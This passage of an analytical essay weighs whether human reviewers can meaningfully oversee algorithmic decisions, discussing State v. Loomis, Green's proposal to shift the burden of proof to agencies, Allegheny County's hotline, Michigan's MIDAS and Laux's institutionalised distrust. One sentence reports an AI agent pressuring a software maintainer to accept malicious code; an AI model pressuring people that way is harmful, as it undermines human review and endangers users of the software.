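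In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score even though the company that made it kept the formula secret. The court required warnings about the score's limits and relied on judges to use their discretion. Later results from Angelova and colleagues suggest that most bail judges cannot tell when a score is wrong. If that holds for other judges, their discretion is a weak reason to accept the secrecy.

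Green wants to move the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

Two cases partly support the objection that Green is too pessimistic about people. Allegheny County's hotline staff, who could see the families' records, overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones. A maintainer refused malicious code while an AI agent was applying pressure, but had a warning from someone who had examined the code. Both cases suggest that oversight can work under particular conditions, which is close to what Green would require an agency to demonstrate.

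Crootof and colleagues' list of roles supports a different reply, that a reviewer who explains a decision or listens to the person affected may be worth having even if accuracy does not improve. That is a good reason to keep the reviewer, but an agency that relies on it should not also claim that the reviewer protects against errors.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that reviewers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and proposes designing institutions around distrust of them. He borrows principles from democratic theory, such as limited terms of office, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. These measures are more practical than abandoning human review, but a panel is slower than a single reviewer and its members can all make the same mistake, as the breast screening panels sometimes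 did.

Most of the fraud accusations that Michigan's MIDAS system issued without human involvement were wrong. Repealing a review requirement while such a system keeps running would leave the people it accuses with even less protection. Green's proposal avoids this only if the agency cannot start the system until its case for using the algorithm has succeeded.

Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test than the claim about human ability. It implies that agencies adopt more bad systems when a rule lets them point to a reviewer, and to test this, researchers would have to compare agencies with and without such rules. Green also attacks the assumption that a person's presence guarantees effective oversight. This assumption is common enough that the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, warned against it in 2025. The Joint Research Centre's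 experiment with biased advice supports the warning.

Green's remedy could have the same problem it is meant to solve. A legislature or public board that had to approve hundreds of these plans a year would have its own queue to review, and the agencies would write both the plans and the evidence for them.
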